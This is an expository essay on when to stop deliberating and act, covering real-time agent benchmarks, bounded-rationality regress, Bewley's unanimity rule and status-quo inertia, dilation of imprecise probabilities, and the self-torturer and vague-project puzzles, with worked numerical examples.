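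An AI judge sorted the failures under the ordinary clock and attributed 41 per cent to poor handling of time. The largest group, 19 per cent of all failures, involved thinking for too long. In a board game with ten seconds per move, one model spent 12.5 seconds checking coordinates before its first move. In another 13 per cent, the model acted when it should have waited or waited when it should have acted, and in 9 per cent it missed a change in the situation. One model correctly closed bookings for a cancelled cruise, but a later update reopened them. The model saw the new screen, waited ten seconds and moved on, leaving bookings open.

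The other test, which has almost the same name, is RealtimeBench, described in *The World Won't Wait* (Pan, Li and colleagues, 2026). It has 180 tasks in six types of game, and the model's last command stays in force while it prepares the next. In a Mario game, for example, the character keeps running towards an enemy while the model decides whether to jump. Pan and colleagues compared GPT-6.1-sol, which took about 19 seconds to respond, with Jev, a model that picks from a list of choices in about half a second. When the games paused for GPT-6.1-sol, it did better than Jev in five of the six types. When the games kept running, GPT-6.1-sol averaged 1.51 out of 100 and Jev averaged 13.51.

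No model averaged more than 16.62, so speed alone was not enough. Pan and colleagues then used the slow model as a teacher. Between games, it studied Jev's failures, tried alternatives in paused games and wrote instructions for later use. After two rounds, Jev's average rose to 24.19, even though Jev never consulted the teacher during play. Similarly, a house buyer who sets a maximum price and lists unacceptable defects before viewing any houses can respond to a survey report in minutes.

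In each of these tests, the designers chose what would happen while the model was thinking, so the same length of thought can be harmless in one game and fatal in another. Standing still in a kitchen may only waste time, but a snake that keeps going straight will eventually hit something. Before thinking for a long time, an agent can choose a safer default, just as a driver unsure of the route can pull over before looking at the map.

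### Deciding how long to decide

Weighing the value of thinking also takes time. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* illustrates the problem with someone deciding how much to save for retirement this year. The person could first choose a method for working out the amount, but before that they could consider how best to compare methods, and so on. The reason for adding the first of these steps seems to apply to the next as well, so there is no obvious place to stop. If every step takes time, the year may end before the person has saved anything.

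Lipman's answer is a mathematical construction that the agent does not have to carry out. A theorist starts with the agent's possible actions, adds every way of thinking about them, then every way of thinking about those, and so on. Lipman proves that this process eventually reaches a point where another round adds nothing new, although it may take infinitely many rounds. At that point, the model contains all the agent's options as the agent sees them, and the theorist can consistently assume that the agent picks the one that seems best.

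This shows that a theory that accounts for the time and effort of thinking can be consistent, but it gives little help to someone with a deadline. *Two paradoxes of bounded rationality* objects that the problems in the series look less and less like any that real people face. Each problem is harder to solve than the last, and the benefit soon becomes small.

Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, admit that choosing the best sequence of thoughts is often harder than the original decision. They propose judging an agent's program by how well it does across the range of situations it will meet, given the speed of its hardware, so that the agent does not have to justify each piece of thinking. For example, a person might set a rule of spending no more than ten minutes choosing a restaurant. An eleventh minute would sometimes lead to a better meal, but the rule can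 still be the best one because working out when to break it would take time every evening.

A small amount of thought about how to think can still be worthwhile. Suppose an agent has ten minutes and can spend two of them finding a method that works twice as fast. It can then do sixteen minutes' worth of work in the remaining eight. If finding the method takes six minutes, the agent can do only eight minutes' worth of work in the remaining four, and would have done better to start at once. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (2018) similarly argues that for agents that already reason well, managing their reasoning perfectly is likely to be worse than not managing it at all, because they reach the same answer with more computation, but a little management can be better than either.

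Muppidi and colleagues rely on this in practice. Their gate makes a single calculation each time, which takes far less time than the planning it controls. It has learned from many earlier games which positions benefit from a longer search, rather than calculating the value of planning from first principles, and the computationally intensive part of that learning took place before the clock started. The regress stops because another level of thought would take more time than it could save.

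Elboher and colleagues faced the same trade-off when they compared methods for deciding when to plan and when to act. Three methods gave the best chance of success on average, but only one was fast enough to use inside a planner. Some simpler rules succeeded slightly less often but ran orders of magnitude faster.

### Decisions that take weeks

A quick learned judgement requires examples to learn from. The gate was trained on many games, each with a score at the end. Most people buy only a few houses in their lives, and they never find out how a purchase would have gone if they had thought for a day less. A government deciding whether to build a dam may not even have an agreed way to score the result. People can draw on others' experience, for example by asking an estate agent how long buyers usually have, but the answer may not apply to the house they want.

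The delays also have different causes. In the games, nearly all the delay comes from the agent's own computation, so a faster processor would help. A house buyer spends most of the time waiting for surveyors, lenders and lawyers, and an hour of thought makes little difference to a purchase that takes months. The timeout rates in the experiments therefore can't be used to estimate how often people or institutions decide too late. Realtime-Bench compared models with people directly, but the results were opposite for different tasks. The 27 participants succeeded in 72 per cent of the games, while no model exceeded about 32 per cent. In the web tasks, the participants succeeded in only 7 per cent and the best model in 52 per cent. The web tasks had unfamiliar rules that people needed time to read.

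Thinking longer can also produce new options. A player of Snake can only turn or go straight, but a buyer who thinks for another evening may realise that the seller might accept a lower price in return for a quick completion. The value of that evening depends on ideas the buyer has not had yet, and their probability is hard to estimate.

A player who thinks for too long in a game of Snake usually finds out within seconds, when the snake hits the wall. But a home buyer may spend three weeks comparing mortgages before learning from the application form that the lender needs six weeks, when the seller will wait only four more. Like the planner that discovers a bus timetable in the last step of its plan, the buyer learns the latest start time only by finishing the plan, after that time has passed.

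## Waiting because no option is clearly better, while the status quo changes

A buyer can finish every calculation in time and still not know whether to buy. Suppose two experienced builders have looked at the house. The first puts the chance that it is sound at 60 per cent, the second at 40 per cent, and the buyer has no reason to trust either more. If a sound house is worth 100 to the buyer and an unsound one −80, as before, the expected value of buying is 28 by the first builder's estimate and −8 by the second's.

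A standard agent would combine the figures. With equal weights, the chance that the house is sound would be 50 per cent and buying would be worth 10, so the buyer should go ahead. But the buyer may feel any weights would be invented, and prefer to keep both figures and admit that neither option is clearly better.

### Choosing with several probability models

This buyer has incomplete preferences. Standard theory assumes that preferences are complete, meaning that for any two options the agent either prefers one or is indifferent between them. Being undecided is different from being indifferent, because an indifferent buyer would go ahead if the seller took £1 off the price. The undecided buyer might not, since even a price cut worth 5 would only raise the two values to 33 and −3. Buying would be better on both builders' figures only after a cut worth more than 8.

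Bewley (1986), in *Knightian Decision Theory*, proposed a theory of choice without completeness. The title refers to the economist Frank Knight, who distinguished risk, where the probabilities are known, from uncertainty, where they are not. In Bewley's theory, the agent has a set of probability models instead of one, and prefers an option only if it has the higher expected utility under every model in the set. Bewley also assumes inertia, meaning that the agent leaves its status quo only for an alternative it prefers. Together, these assumptions give the unanimity rule, under which the agent leaves the status quo only if an alternative has higher expected utility under every model, so an undecided buyer does not buy.

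Inertia does not follow from incomplete preferences. If the models rank the options differently, they give no more reason to stay than to move. A review of the published version, *Knightian decision theory. I* (2002), says the paper's central problem is to make the inertia assumption precise and defend its rationality, and notes that Bewley offers three versions of the assumption.

Ortoleva (2008), in *Status Quo Bias, Multiple Priors and Uncertainty Aversion*, reaches the same rule from the opposite direction, starting with the observation that people like an option more when they already have it. Under some further conditions, an agent with this bias acts as if it feared making a wrong move, and gives up what it has only when every model in a set favours the change. Ortoleva also adds a rule for choosing among several alternatives that all beat the status quo, since the models may disagree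 about which of these is best. The theory fits an experiment by Roca and colleagues. People usually prefer bets with known odds, but participants who were given a bet with unknown odds tended to keep it when offered one with known odds in exchange.

### Three ways of leaving things alone

In *Status quo bias in decision making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) found that people stick with the status quo disproportionately often, both in experiments and in university staff's choices of health and retirement plans. They describe the status quo as "doing nothing or maintaining one's current or previous decision", but doing nothing and maintaining a decision can be different things when circumstances change.

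Suppose damp is slowly lifting the paint on a museum's painting, and the curators cannot agree whether to restore it. They might try to keep the painting as it is by buying a dehumidifier and running it day and night. They might try to keep their options open by sticking tissue over the loose flakes, which changes how the painting looks but lets them choose any restoration method later. Or they might leave the painting alone, in which case the paint falls off. If the air were dry, leaving it alone would also keep the painting as it is and their options open.

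A curator who says "let's leave it alone until we agree" could mean any of these. If the museum does not intervene, the paint will fall off, so the status quo is the loss of the paint. The unanimity rule is much less cautious than it sounds if the agent treats this loss as the status quo while picturing the painting as it looks today.

### A falling status quo

A charity looks after a lake whose water quality scores 10 today. Without treatment, the score will fall by 1 a year and reach 0 in year 10. The charity cares only about the score in year 10, and it can treat the lake once, at any time up to year 5. Treatment leads to a final score of 12 under one of two models and 4 under the other, regardless of when it happens.

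| Year | Score now | Final score if treated this year | Final score if never treated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 12 or 4 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 12 or 4 | 0 |
| 5 | 5 | 12 or 4 | 0 |
| 7 | 3 | Too late to treat | 0 |

If the charity compares treatment with the current score, treatment is not better under both models until it is too late. In year 0, the current score is 10, and treatment would give 12 under the optimistic model or 4 under the pessimistic one. By year 5, the last chance to treat, the current score has fallen to 5, still one point above the pessimistic prediction. By year 7, the score is 3 and treatment would be better under both models, but it is no longer available. The charity therefore never acts and ends with 0.

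The charity should compare treatment with the result of waiting. In year 5, the result of waiting is 0, so treatment is better under both models. Before then, the charity loses nothing by waiting, as long as it treats the lake in year 5. If there were a 10 per cent chance each year that the treatment would become unavailable, waiting from year 0 to year 1 would reduce the two expected results to at most 10.8 and 3.6. The charity should then treat the lake immediately unless it expected to learn something useful. This would hold under both models, even though their estimates of how well the treatment works differ.

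Further research on that disagreement would be worth nothing here, because the charity would treat the lake whichever model a study supported.

The charity's mistake is in how it applies the unanimity rule. In the formal theories, the status quo is an act with a consequence in every state of the world, and an accurate description of those consequences would include the decline. *Knightian Decision Theory, Part II. Intertemporal Problems* (Bewley, 1987) extends the theory to choices over time by comparing whole programmes of action. A programme is maximal if the agent prefers no other programme to it. Never treating the lake is not maximal, because treating it in year 5 is better under both models. Bewley also shows that in certain circumstances an agent can achieve a maximal programme by making a limited calculation in each period that ignores distant future states. That shortcut would be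 dangerous for the charity, because everything it cares about happens in year 10.

Even when treatment is compared with what would happen without it, the models may still disagree about whether it helps. Suppose a third model predicts that the score will stop falling at 5 without treatment and that treatment would lead to a score of 4. Compared with no treatment, treatment then leaves the score 12 points higher under one model, 4 points higher under another and 1 point lower under the third. Under the unanimity rule, that one-point loss is enough to block treatment.

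### Reasons for leaving a choice open

*Choice deferral and ambiguity aversion* (Kopylov, 2009) offers a way out of this deadlock by having the agent require unanimity only while it can postpone the choice. The agent expects to learn more and then maximise expected utility, but does not know what probabilities it will hold by then. The set of models represents these possible future beliefs, so the agent commits now only if it would find the choice acceptable under all of them.

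Kopylov illustrates this with an urn of 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the rest are green or blue in unknown proportions. Someone who can wait until the exact contents are announced should not yet choose between a bet on red and a bet on green. But they can immediately choose a bet on "green or blue" over a bet on red, because they already know that 60 balls are green or blue and only 30 are red.

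When the agent cannot wait, it uses a complete rule, meaning one that ranks every pair of options. It values each option at

(1 − ε) × (expected utility by its own best estimate) + ε × (expected utility under the worst model)

where ε, a number between 0 and 1, measures its aversion to unknown odds. Suppose each bet pays £90 and the person's best estimate is that there are 30 green balls. The bet on red is worth £30. If ε is 0.5, the bet on green is worth 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 0 = £15, so the person bets on red.

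Under the same rule, the charity should treat in year 5, even with the third model included. If the charity gives the three models equal weight, treatment has an average final score of 6.7 and a worst score of 4, compared with 1.7 and 0 for doing nothing. Treatment is therefore better for every value of ε. An agent of this kind can reasonably wait for unanimity in year 4 and act without it in year 5, but only if it knows that year 5 is the last chance.

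People also postpone choices for reasons unrelated to their beliefs, such as wanting to put off thinking. Kopylov suggests separating these motives from belief-based ones by charging a small fee for postponement, perhaps 10 euro cents. Someone who can already tell what they will choose later has no reason to pay it.

Pejsachowicz and Toussaert (2017), in *Choice deferral, indecisiveness and preference for flexibility*, study the rule "Whenever in doubt, don't commit; just leave options open." Their agent chooses between menus, which are sets of options to pick from later. They find that, under the field's usual assumptions, even the slightest indecisiveness makes an agent who follows this rule prefer flexibility everywhere. Such an agent could never prefer a menu with some options removed, whereas a dieter might prefer a restaurant that serves no desserts.

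Indecision can also have the opposite effect. *Indecisiveness aversion and preference for commitment* (2012) models an agent who fears that, when undecided, it will pick whichever option turns out to be worst, so it prefers menus with fewer hard-to-rank options. In year 5, the charity cannot follow the advice to leave options open, because waiting would commit it as firmly as treatment would.

Gerasimou (2016), in *Indecisiveness, Undesirability and Overload Revealed Through Rational Choice Deferral*, separates three reasons why someone might choose nothing:

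- None of the options is good enough. The person chooses the best one only if it exceeds a fixed threshold.
- The person cannot compare the options, and chooses one only if it is at least as good as every other.
- There are too many options. The person chooses the best one if the list is simple enough, and otherwise chooses nothing.

Gerasimou illustrates indecision with a story about the economist Thomas Schelling, who went to a bookshop to buy an encyclopedia, found two attractive ones, could not decide between them and left with neither. He would happily have bought either if it had been the only one. Tversky and Shafir reported similar behaviour in experiments in 1992. In Gerasimou's summary, when each of two options is better than the other in some important respect, many people will choose either one if it is offered alone but neither if both are available.

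Bewley's rule addresses a different problem. Schelling had no doubt that either encyclopedia was better than none, so a rule that compared each book only with the status quo would not have stopped him from buying. He was looking for unanimity about which book was best. Gerasimou cites research by Luce suggesting that people in this position may defer because they expect to feel regret or blame themselves if they choose the worse option.

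Schelling could go back to the shop the next day, but the charity's options can expire. Suppose it has two treatments that it cannot combine. One leads to a final score of 12 under the first model and 4 under the second, and the other leads to 4 under the first and 12 under the second. Neither treatment is better under both models, but either is better than a score of 0. If the charity keeps trying to rank them until year 6, it will lose both. Choosing by coin toss in year 5 would guarantee a score of at least 4.

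The other two causes of deferral need different remedies. A person with too many options can shorten the list, whereas more research would only lengthen it. A person waiting for something good enough may need to lower the threshold. If the charity insists on a treatment with an expected final score of at least 10, because that was the lake's score when it started looking, it will reject an expected score of 8 every year until no options remain.

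### A price for not choosing

Hill objects that Bewley's rule does not specify how much deferral is worth. If the models disagree, the agent stays with the status quo, but the rule provides no way to compare the benefit of not choosing with a delegation fee or the losses from a delay. Hill derives the value of deferral from the confidence that a decision requires.

Hill's agent is more confident in some beliefs than in others. Each level of confidence has its own set of models. The sets are nested like Russian dolls, with a single best-estimate model at the centre. A higher level of confidence has a larger set, because the agent then has to take more possibilities seriously. The agent chooses as follows:

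1. It judges how much confidence the decision demands, which depends on how important the decision is, and takes the corresponding set of models.
2. It looks for an option that is at least as good as all the others under every model in the set. If there is one, the agent chooses it, however cheap deferral may be.
3. If there is none, the agent compares the cost of deferring with the psychological cost of deciding without enough confidence. The psychological cost is higher for decisions that demand more confidence. If it exceeds the cost of deferring, the agent defers.
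4. Otherwise, the agent chooses the option with the highest expected utility under its best-estimate model.

Suppose an investor can bet, at even odds, that a regulator will approve a drug. Her best estimate of the chance of approval is 60 per cent. For a £10 bet, she considers probabilities from 55 to 65 per cent, and she takes the bet because it is favourable at all of them. For a £1 million bet, she considers probabilities from 40 to 80 per cent, and the bet is favourable at only some of them. If she would give up £20,000 to avoid deciding without enough confidence, she will pay an adviser £5,000 to take over the decision. If the adviser charges £50,000, she returns to her best estimate and takes the bet.

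Hill's investor will pay to delegate the £1 million bet but not a £10 bet on the same event, because she is already confident enough to make the small bet herself. If she delegated only because the adviser was better informed, she would pay at least a little to delegate the small bet too.

Hill then combines the two motives. When the agent lacks confidence, the value of deferring is the value of the information gained, minus the cost of deferral, plus the psychological cost of deciding. If the adviser charges £5,000 for information worth only £3,000, the investor loses £2,000 on the information, but she still delegates because she would pay £20,000 to avoid the decision. An economist who assumed that the fee reflected the value of the adviser's information would overestimate that value.

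This plausibly describes how people behave, but it can be bad advice. The £20,000 measures the investor's discomfort, and would be the same if the adviser chose by tossing a coin. Because the discomfort grows with the importance of the decision, people may pay the most to avoid choosing when they have the most to lose by avoiding it. Hill notes that, in earlier work by O'Donoghue and Rabin, people with a single task procrastinate less as it becomes more important. Reluctance to decide could offset that effect, and might help explain why people put off choosing a pension.

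The agent also has to work out how much it would lose by deferring, because Hill's basic model does not describe what happens after a deferral. The charity with one treatment and the original two models loses nothing by deferring from year 4 to year 5, but it loses 8 points by deferring from year 5 to year 6 if its best estimate gives the models equal weight. If it assumed that the second deferral would also lose nothing, it would defer again.

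### News that widens the disagreement

Waiting for unanimity makes most sense if new evidence will bring the models into agreement, as it often does in the long run. Stewart and Nielsen, in *Distention for Sets of Probabilities*, recall the standard result that, under a few conditions, differences between starting probabilities "wash out" as evidence accumulates. But they repeat an observation by Seidenfeld and coauthors that the short run is often of greater interest, and an agent with an expiring option can use only the evidence that arrives before the deadline.

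An agent with several models normally updates each one separately on the evidence (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Imprecise Probabilities*). The updated models can be further apart than before, whatever the evidence turns out to be. Seidenfeld and Wasserman (1993) named this effect dilation in *Dilation for Sets of Probabilities*.

Bradley and Steele (2016), in *Can free evidence be bad?*, give an example with two urns, X and Y, each containing ten marbles. Ten of the twenty marbles are black and ten are white, but nobody knows how the colours are divided between the urns. A fair coin determines which urn a marble will come from. The agent can bet on black, gaining 3 if it is right and losing 1 if it is wrong. Any extra black marbles in one urn are missing from the other, so the chance of black is exactly 50 per cent however the colours are divided. The bet has an expected value of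 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1, so the agent should take it.

Now suppose the agent can first learn, for free, which urn the coin has selected. If it is X, the chance of black could be anything from 0 to 100 per cent, because X might contain no black marbles or only black marbles. The same is true if it is Y. The bet could then be worth anything from −1 to 3, and under some models it is worse than not betting. An agent that follows the unanimity rule would take the bet today, but if it waits to learn the urn, it will turn the bet down whichever urn was selected.

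An agent that judges options by their worst expected result can even be willing to give something up to avoid information. Betting without the news is worth 1 to it, but it foresees that after hearing the news it would decline the bet, which is worth 0. It would therefore give up any amount less than 1 to avoid the news. Wasserman and Seidenfeld (1994), in *The dilation phenomenon in robust Bayesian inference*, point out that this conflicts with Good's theorem, which assumes a single probability model.

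The agent knew no more about the contents of X or Y before the news, but that did not matter while the two unknowns cancelled out. Dilation depends on the agent not knowing how the news bears on the question. Seidenfeld and Wasserman worked out the conditions under which dilation occurs and identified some sets of models that are immune to it. An agent that knows these conditions can check in advance whether the evidence it is waiting for might cause dilation.

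Bradley and Steele's *Uncertainty, learning, and the "Problem" of dilation* examines two other remedies: changing how agents update their models, and restricting which sets of models they may have. In the 2016 paper, they argue that dilation is not a good reason to abandon the usual updating rule. They recommend a more permissive decision rule, which excludes an option only if another option is better under every model. They prove that this rule never requires an agent to pay to avoid free evidence, though it sometimes permits the agent to do so. The rule also has no bias towards the status quo. After learning which urn it is, the agent may bet or not, so waiting no longer ensures that the agent will do nothing.

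Clinicians can also produce dilation by following standard guidance on interpreting tests, as Obradović and Ziegler (2026) show in *Knowing Less After a Diagnostic Test*. Suppose a patient has a 50 per cent chance of being ill, and a test detects 90 per cent of cases. Studies leave it unclear whether the test correctly clears 80 per cent of healthy people or only 10 per cent. If it clears only 10 per cent, healthy and ill people are equally likely to test positive, and the result provides no information about whether the patient is ill. The probability of illness is therefore between 50 and 82 per cent after a positive result, and between 11 and 50 per cent after a negative one. Either result replaces the original 50 per cent with a range that includes it.

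In general, a test has this effect if the evidence is consistent with the test being either informative or uninformative. Researchers often create this uncertainty by comparing a new test with an imperfect one. Obradović and Ziegler applied their method to an influential study of chest CT scans for COVID-19, which had estimated that the scans detected 96.5 per cent of the cases found by a laboratory test. They found that the data were consistent with dilation. A clinician who knew this and judged treatments by their worst expected result would have no reason to order the scan, and a good reason not to if it cost money or delayed treatment.

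Even when dilation does not occur, waiting may fail to narrow the disagreement. The builder who thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that the house is sound must, averaged over the possible results of a survey, still have a probability of 60 per cent afterwards, so at least one result must leave it at 60 per cent or higher. A buyer therefore cannot be sure that a survey will lower the most optimistic figure or, by the same argument, raise the most pessimistic one. *Constriction for sets of probabilities* (2023) gives conditions under which no experiment is certain to narrow the range of probabilities, and *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating* (Gong and Meng, 2017) shows that the usual updating rule is never guaranteed to narrow a range that initially runs from 0 to 1. A good survey will probably still help the buyer, but a buyer who waits for the experts to agree cannot know when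 the wait will end.

### What inertia protects

The best argument for inertia is that it keeps an agent from making moves without good reason. Suppose a saver has a fund worth 10 under one model and 4 under another. A salesman offers to exchange it for a fund worth 4 and 10. Neither fund is better under both models, so the saver might see no harm in accepting. The salesman then offers the original fund back for a fee of 1, which leaves it worth 9 and 3. Again neither option is better under both models, and the saver accepts. Neither exchange looked clearly bad, but together they leave the saver worse off under both models.

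Inertia stops this at the first exchange. Gerasimou likewise notes that people who choose only when they can identify a best option are safe from such manipulation, while people who accept any option that is not clearly worse may not be. Staying put can also draw on other people's knowledge, as when an employee keeps a default pension plan because most people probably choose it. But Gilboa and Wang (2017) warn in *On Deciding When to Decide* that such imitation can lead a whole group to follow a poor choice.

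Inertia protects the saver from bad trades, but the fund itself can still lose value. If the original fund loses 1 while the saver refuses every exchange, it is worth 9 and 3, the same loss the salesman could have caused.

The argument still applies when the status quo is changing, as long as the agent compares each move with the future it would replace. A saver who expects the fund to fall from 10 and 4 to 9 and 3 still has no unanimous reason to exchange it for one worth 4 and 10. The decline is a reason to look for alternatives, but not to accept just any alternative. Inertia is also harmless while an option stays open and keeps its value, as the lake treatment does until year 5.

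The case for keeping the status quo is much weaker when the models disagree about what the status quo will become. With the third model, the charity does not know whether an untreated lake will end at 5 or at 0, so leaving the lake alone is as much a gamble as treating it. If the score were certain to stay at 10, the charity could reasonably demand strong evidence before risking a fall to 4. But in year 5 the score is probably on its way to 0, and if the charity still demands the same evidence, it gives up the treatment to protect a score it has little chance of keeping.

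## Why every single delay can look justified and the whole delay be a mistake

The charity had a definite deadline for treating the lake, but many tasks have none. Nobody can name the last day on which a person could start writing a book or saving for old age, so the person can always put it off once more. Each delay may have a good reason, yet the whole series can end badly. This can happen because each delay does too little damage to notice, because the reward for acting keeps growing, or because the agent counts on its later self to act.

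### Damage too small to notice

In *The puzzle of the self-torturer* (1990), the philosopher Warren Quinn imagined a person who wears a device that passes an electric current through the body. The dial has 1,001 settings, from 0 (off) to 1,000. Once a week the person may turn it up by one setting and receive $10,000, but may never turn it down again. In the wording White (2017) quotes, the person can also try out different settings each week before deciding, and so knows what the high ones feel like. Turning up the dial resembles putting off a task for a week, because the benefit is immediate and the damage stays.

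The puzzle runs as follows:

1. The person cannot feel any difference between one setting and the next.
2. So at every setting, the person prefers to turn the dial and take the money.
3. Acting on that preference every week leads to setting 1,000, which is agonising.
4. At that point, the person would give back all the money to return to 0.

These preferences form a loop, because the person prefers 1 to 0, 2 to 1 and so on up to 1,000, but prefers 0 to 1,000. No utility function can represent them, so the person is irrational under standard theory, although each preference seems ordinary. Quinn thought most people were in a similar position. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), his example was eating, where one more bite never makes anyone look fatter but a great many bites do.

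In *Self torture and group beneficence*, Arntzenius and McCarthy (1997) argue that Quinn's reasoning is mistaken. They imagine the person trying the settings many times in different orders and describing the pain each time. The descriptions at 0 and 1,000 differ, so somewhere between them two neighbouring settings must differ in how often the person uses each description. For example, the person might call one setting "slightly painful" 96.3 per cent of the time and "moderately painful" 3.7 per cent, and the next setting 96 and 4 per cent. This difference is evidence that the next setting hurts a little more on average. A person who takes this into account will reach a setting where the extra expected pain outweighs another $10,000, and should stop there.

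Tenenbaum and Raffman, in *Vague Projects and the Puzzle of the Self-Torturer*, reply that the person may care only about how the current feels now, whatever words they might use on other occasions. The puzzle also remains if each step hurts slightly more. Many people would accept a barely noticeable pain for $100,000, the sum in their version, but would not accept agony for any sum. They add the case of Barry, whose back already hurts as much as a fairly high setting would. Researchers offer him $100,000 to take a single injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse, and they will make no further offers. It seems reasonable for Barry to accept. But if the extra pain is why the self-torturer should refuse at that level, Barry should refuse too.

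In *Against the no-difference argument*, Elga (2023) reaches a similar conclusion to Arntzenius and McCarthy without relying on reports of pain. Elga considers a discomfort machine with settings from 0 to 1,000, which a group of people can turn up on a victim. Suppose a fair lottery picks a setting from 0 to 999, and someone proposes adding one to the result. If no single step makes the victim worse off, the addition does no harm whatever the result. But it replaces a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting 0, which causes no discomfort, with a 1-in-1,000 chance of setting 1,000, which causes horrible discomfort, and leaves the chances of all other settings unchanged. The new lottery is plainly worse, so nobody can consistently hold both that every step is harmless and that harmless acts are always permissible.

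An agent should not assume that one more day of delay is harmless just because it can't see any difference. Suppose a thousand days of neglect will ruin a roof that costs £20,000 to replace. Each day of delay costs £20 on average, even if nobody could tell Tuesday's roof from Monday's. An owner who postpones the repair each day to save a £5 trip to the builder's merchant is losing money.

### Tasks with no decisive moment

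Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer's difficulty is part of a much wider one. They call avoiding severe pain a vague project, meaning one that a person does not complete at any definite moment. Writing a book is another. It takes thousands of small efforts, any one of which the author could skip and still finish. On many afternoons the author would rather read the newspaper, and one more article would not stop the book from appearing, but an author who always read one more would never write it.

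A shopper who needs milk and passes seven shops on the way home can skip the first six, but must then stop at the seventh. The book has no equivalent last chance, so on any given afternoon the author can truthfully say that today's work is not necessary.

Tenenbaum and Raffman conclude that a pattern of choices can be irrational even if no single choice in it is, which they call "top-down irrationality". Someone with a vague project, such as writing a book, has to do enough work over the whole period, and has permission to work on a particular afternoon even if something else would be better for that afternoon taken alone. On this view, the writer should ask whether the days as a whole are producing a book, because the correct answer to "does one more day matter?" may be no every day until the project has failed.

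To ask that, the agent has to know about the other days. Tenenbaum and Raffman describe an amnesiac self-torturer who forgets each turn of the dial, blames the pain on an injury and does not expect another offer. This person seems rational at every step, even the last. Similarly, in an office where the staff change often, each new manager who grants a one-month extension may be acting sensibly if they don't know about the previous thirty.

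Elson, in *Tenenbaum and Raffaman on Vague Projects, the Self-Torturer, and the Sorites*, answers that the puzzle requires no new theory of rationality because it is a version of the sorites, or paradox of the heap. Taking one grain from a heap of sand always seems to leave a heap. Applied repeatedly, this principle implies that five grains are a heap. Most philosophers conclude that the principle is false for some number of grains, though they disagree about whether there is an exact number that nobody knows or no fact about which number it is. If the self-torturer's puzzle works the same way, "one more turn is always better" is also false at some turn.

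Elson's clearest example comes from Richard Tuck. A shepherd wants to build a cairn, a pile of stones that marks a path, before nightfall. One stone never seems to make the difference between a cairn and a collection of stones, so the shepherd can always start a few minutes later. Eventually there is too little time left, and the shepherd has gone from thinking it is too early to bother to thinking it is too late, without a moment in between when starting seemed necessary.

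The difficulty disappears if the numbers are exact. Suppose a shepherd wants to build a cairn that takes 15 stones and is worth 200. Each stone takes half an hour and uses up leisure worth 4, and nightfall is ten hours away. The shepherd can start as late as two and a half hours from now and still gain 200 − 15 × 4 = 140. Waiting until then is right, but waiting another half-hour is a serious mistake because the cairn can no longer be finished by nightfall.

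In the vague case, the shepherd can still reason about the range in which that mistake lies. Suppose 18 stones are certainly enough and 11 are certainly too few, with each threshold from 12 to 18 equally likely. Each stone in that range has about a 14 per cent chance of completing the cairn. A stone is worth moving if that chance is above 4/200, or 2 per cent, so the shepherd should aim for 18 and start after an hour. Three of those stones will probably be unnecessary, but the loss from moving them is only 12 in total.

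Elson also gives a numerical version of the self-torturer, in which each turn of the dial adds 5 units of benefit from money, while the pain grows by about a third per setting. The turn from 9 to 10 adds about 4.4 units of pain, and the turn from 10 to 11 adds about 5.8, so the person should stop at 10. By setting 16, the person is worse off than if they had never started. If the person's preferences are vague, the best stopping point becomes a range of settings. Elson advises stopping somewhere in that range, because no setting in it is clearly better than another, and every setting outside it is clearly worse than some setting inside.

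Elson holds that one more day does matter at some point, even though the agent cannot tell which day. Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that there has to be such a day. On both views, the shepherd should begin before being forced to. They differ more over repeated risks. Tenenbaum and Raffman suppose that every cigarette carries the same small, independent chance of causing cancer. Every choice to smoke is then identical, so standard theory seems to allow only always smoking or never smoking, but a sensible person might smoke a few and quit.

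An agent whose option has a constant lapse rate faces the same choice each day. If one day's delay is worth a 1-in-1,000 risk of losing the option, standard theory implies that the next day's delay is worth it too, although a thousand days of delay carry a 63 per cent risk. A defender of the theory can say that an agent who would refuse the 63 per cent risk, even in return for a thousand days of benefits, has probably overvalued the benefit of a single day. That seems a fair answer if the benefits add up, but it is less convincing if the agent mainly wanted the first few days.

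### Rewards that keep growing

In other cases, no single delay does any damage. In 1983 the philosopher John Pollock described EverBetter wine, which keeps improving forever. On any day, an immortal owner would do better to wait until the next day to drink it, but an owner who always waits never drinks it. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne (2003), in *Bayesianism, Infinite Decisions, and Binding*, cite Pollock's puzzle as similar to one of their own and mention Landesman's more realistic 1995 variant about a charitable trust. If the fund grows faster than the cost of helping people, the trustees can always do more good by spending it later, so they never help anyone.

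A button that gives the agent t units if pressed after t steps has the same structure. Waiting one more step before pressing always yields one more unit, so there is no best time to press, but an agent that never presses gets nothing.

Settling for a good enough result does not solve the problem. In *Infinity in ethics* (Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2001), Peter Vallentyne considers an agent who is satisfied with any result worth at least n units. Once n units are available, the agent may take them, but postponing is also satisfactory because even more is now within reach. The same is true after each postponement, so the agent never has to stop.

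Predicting its own behaviour doesn't help the agent either. Waiting is better if it expects to press the button at some later step, and pressing now is better if it expects never to press later. But it can't correctly predict that it will press at step 50 and never afterwards. If it expected never to press again, it would press at step 51, and foreseeing that, it would wait at step 50. The same reasoning rules out every schedule of waiting and pressing.

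The possibility of a lapse changes the problem completely. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance at each step that the button stops working. The expected value of a plan to press at step t is t × 0.9^t:

| Planned step | Chance the button still works | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.90 |
| 5 | 59% | 2.95 |
| 9 | 39% | 3.49 |
| 10 | 35% | 3.49 |
| 15 | 21% | 3.09 |
| 30 | 4% | 1.27 |
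| 50 | 0.5% | 0.26 |

The best plans are to press at step 9 or step 10, each worth about 3.5. Early on, waiting another step increases the reward by a large proportion, from 1 to 2 or from 2 to 3. By step 10 it adds only a tenth, too little to make up for a 10 per cent risk of losing everything. If the risk were 1 per cent, the agent should wait until step 99 or 100.

This stopping point still makes sense when the agent reaches it. At step 10, pressing is worth 10 and waiting one more step is worth 0.9 × 11 = 9.9. An agent that works out the best time in advance therefore has no reason to change its mind, as long as its estimate of the lapse rate stays the same.

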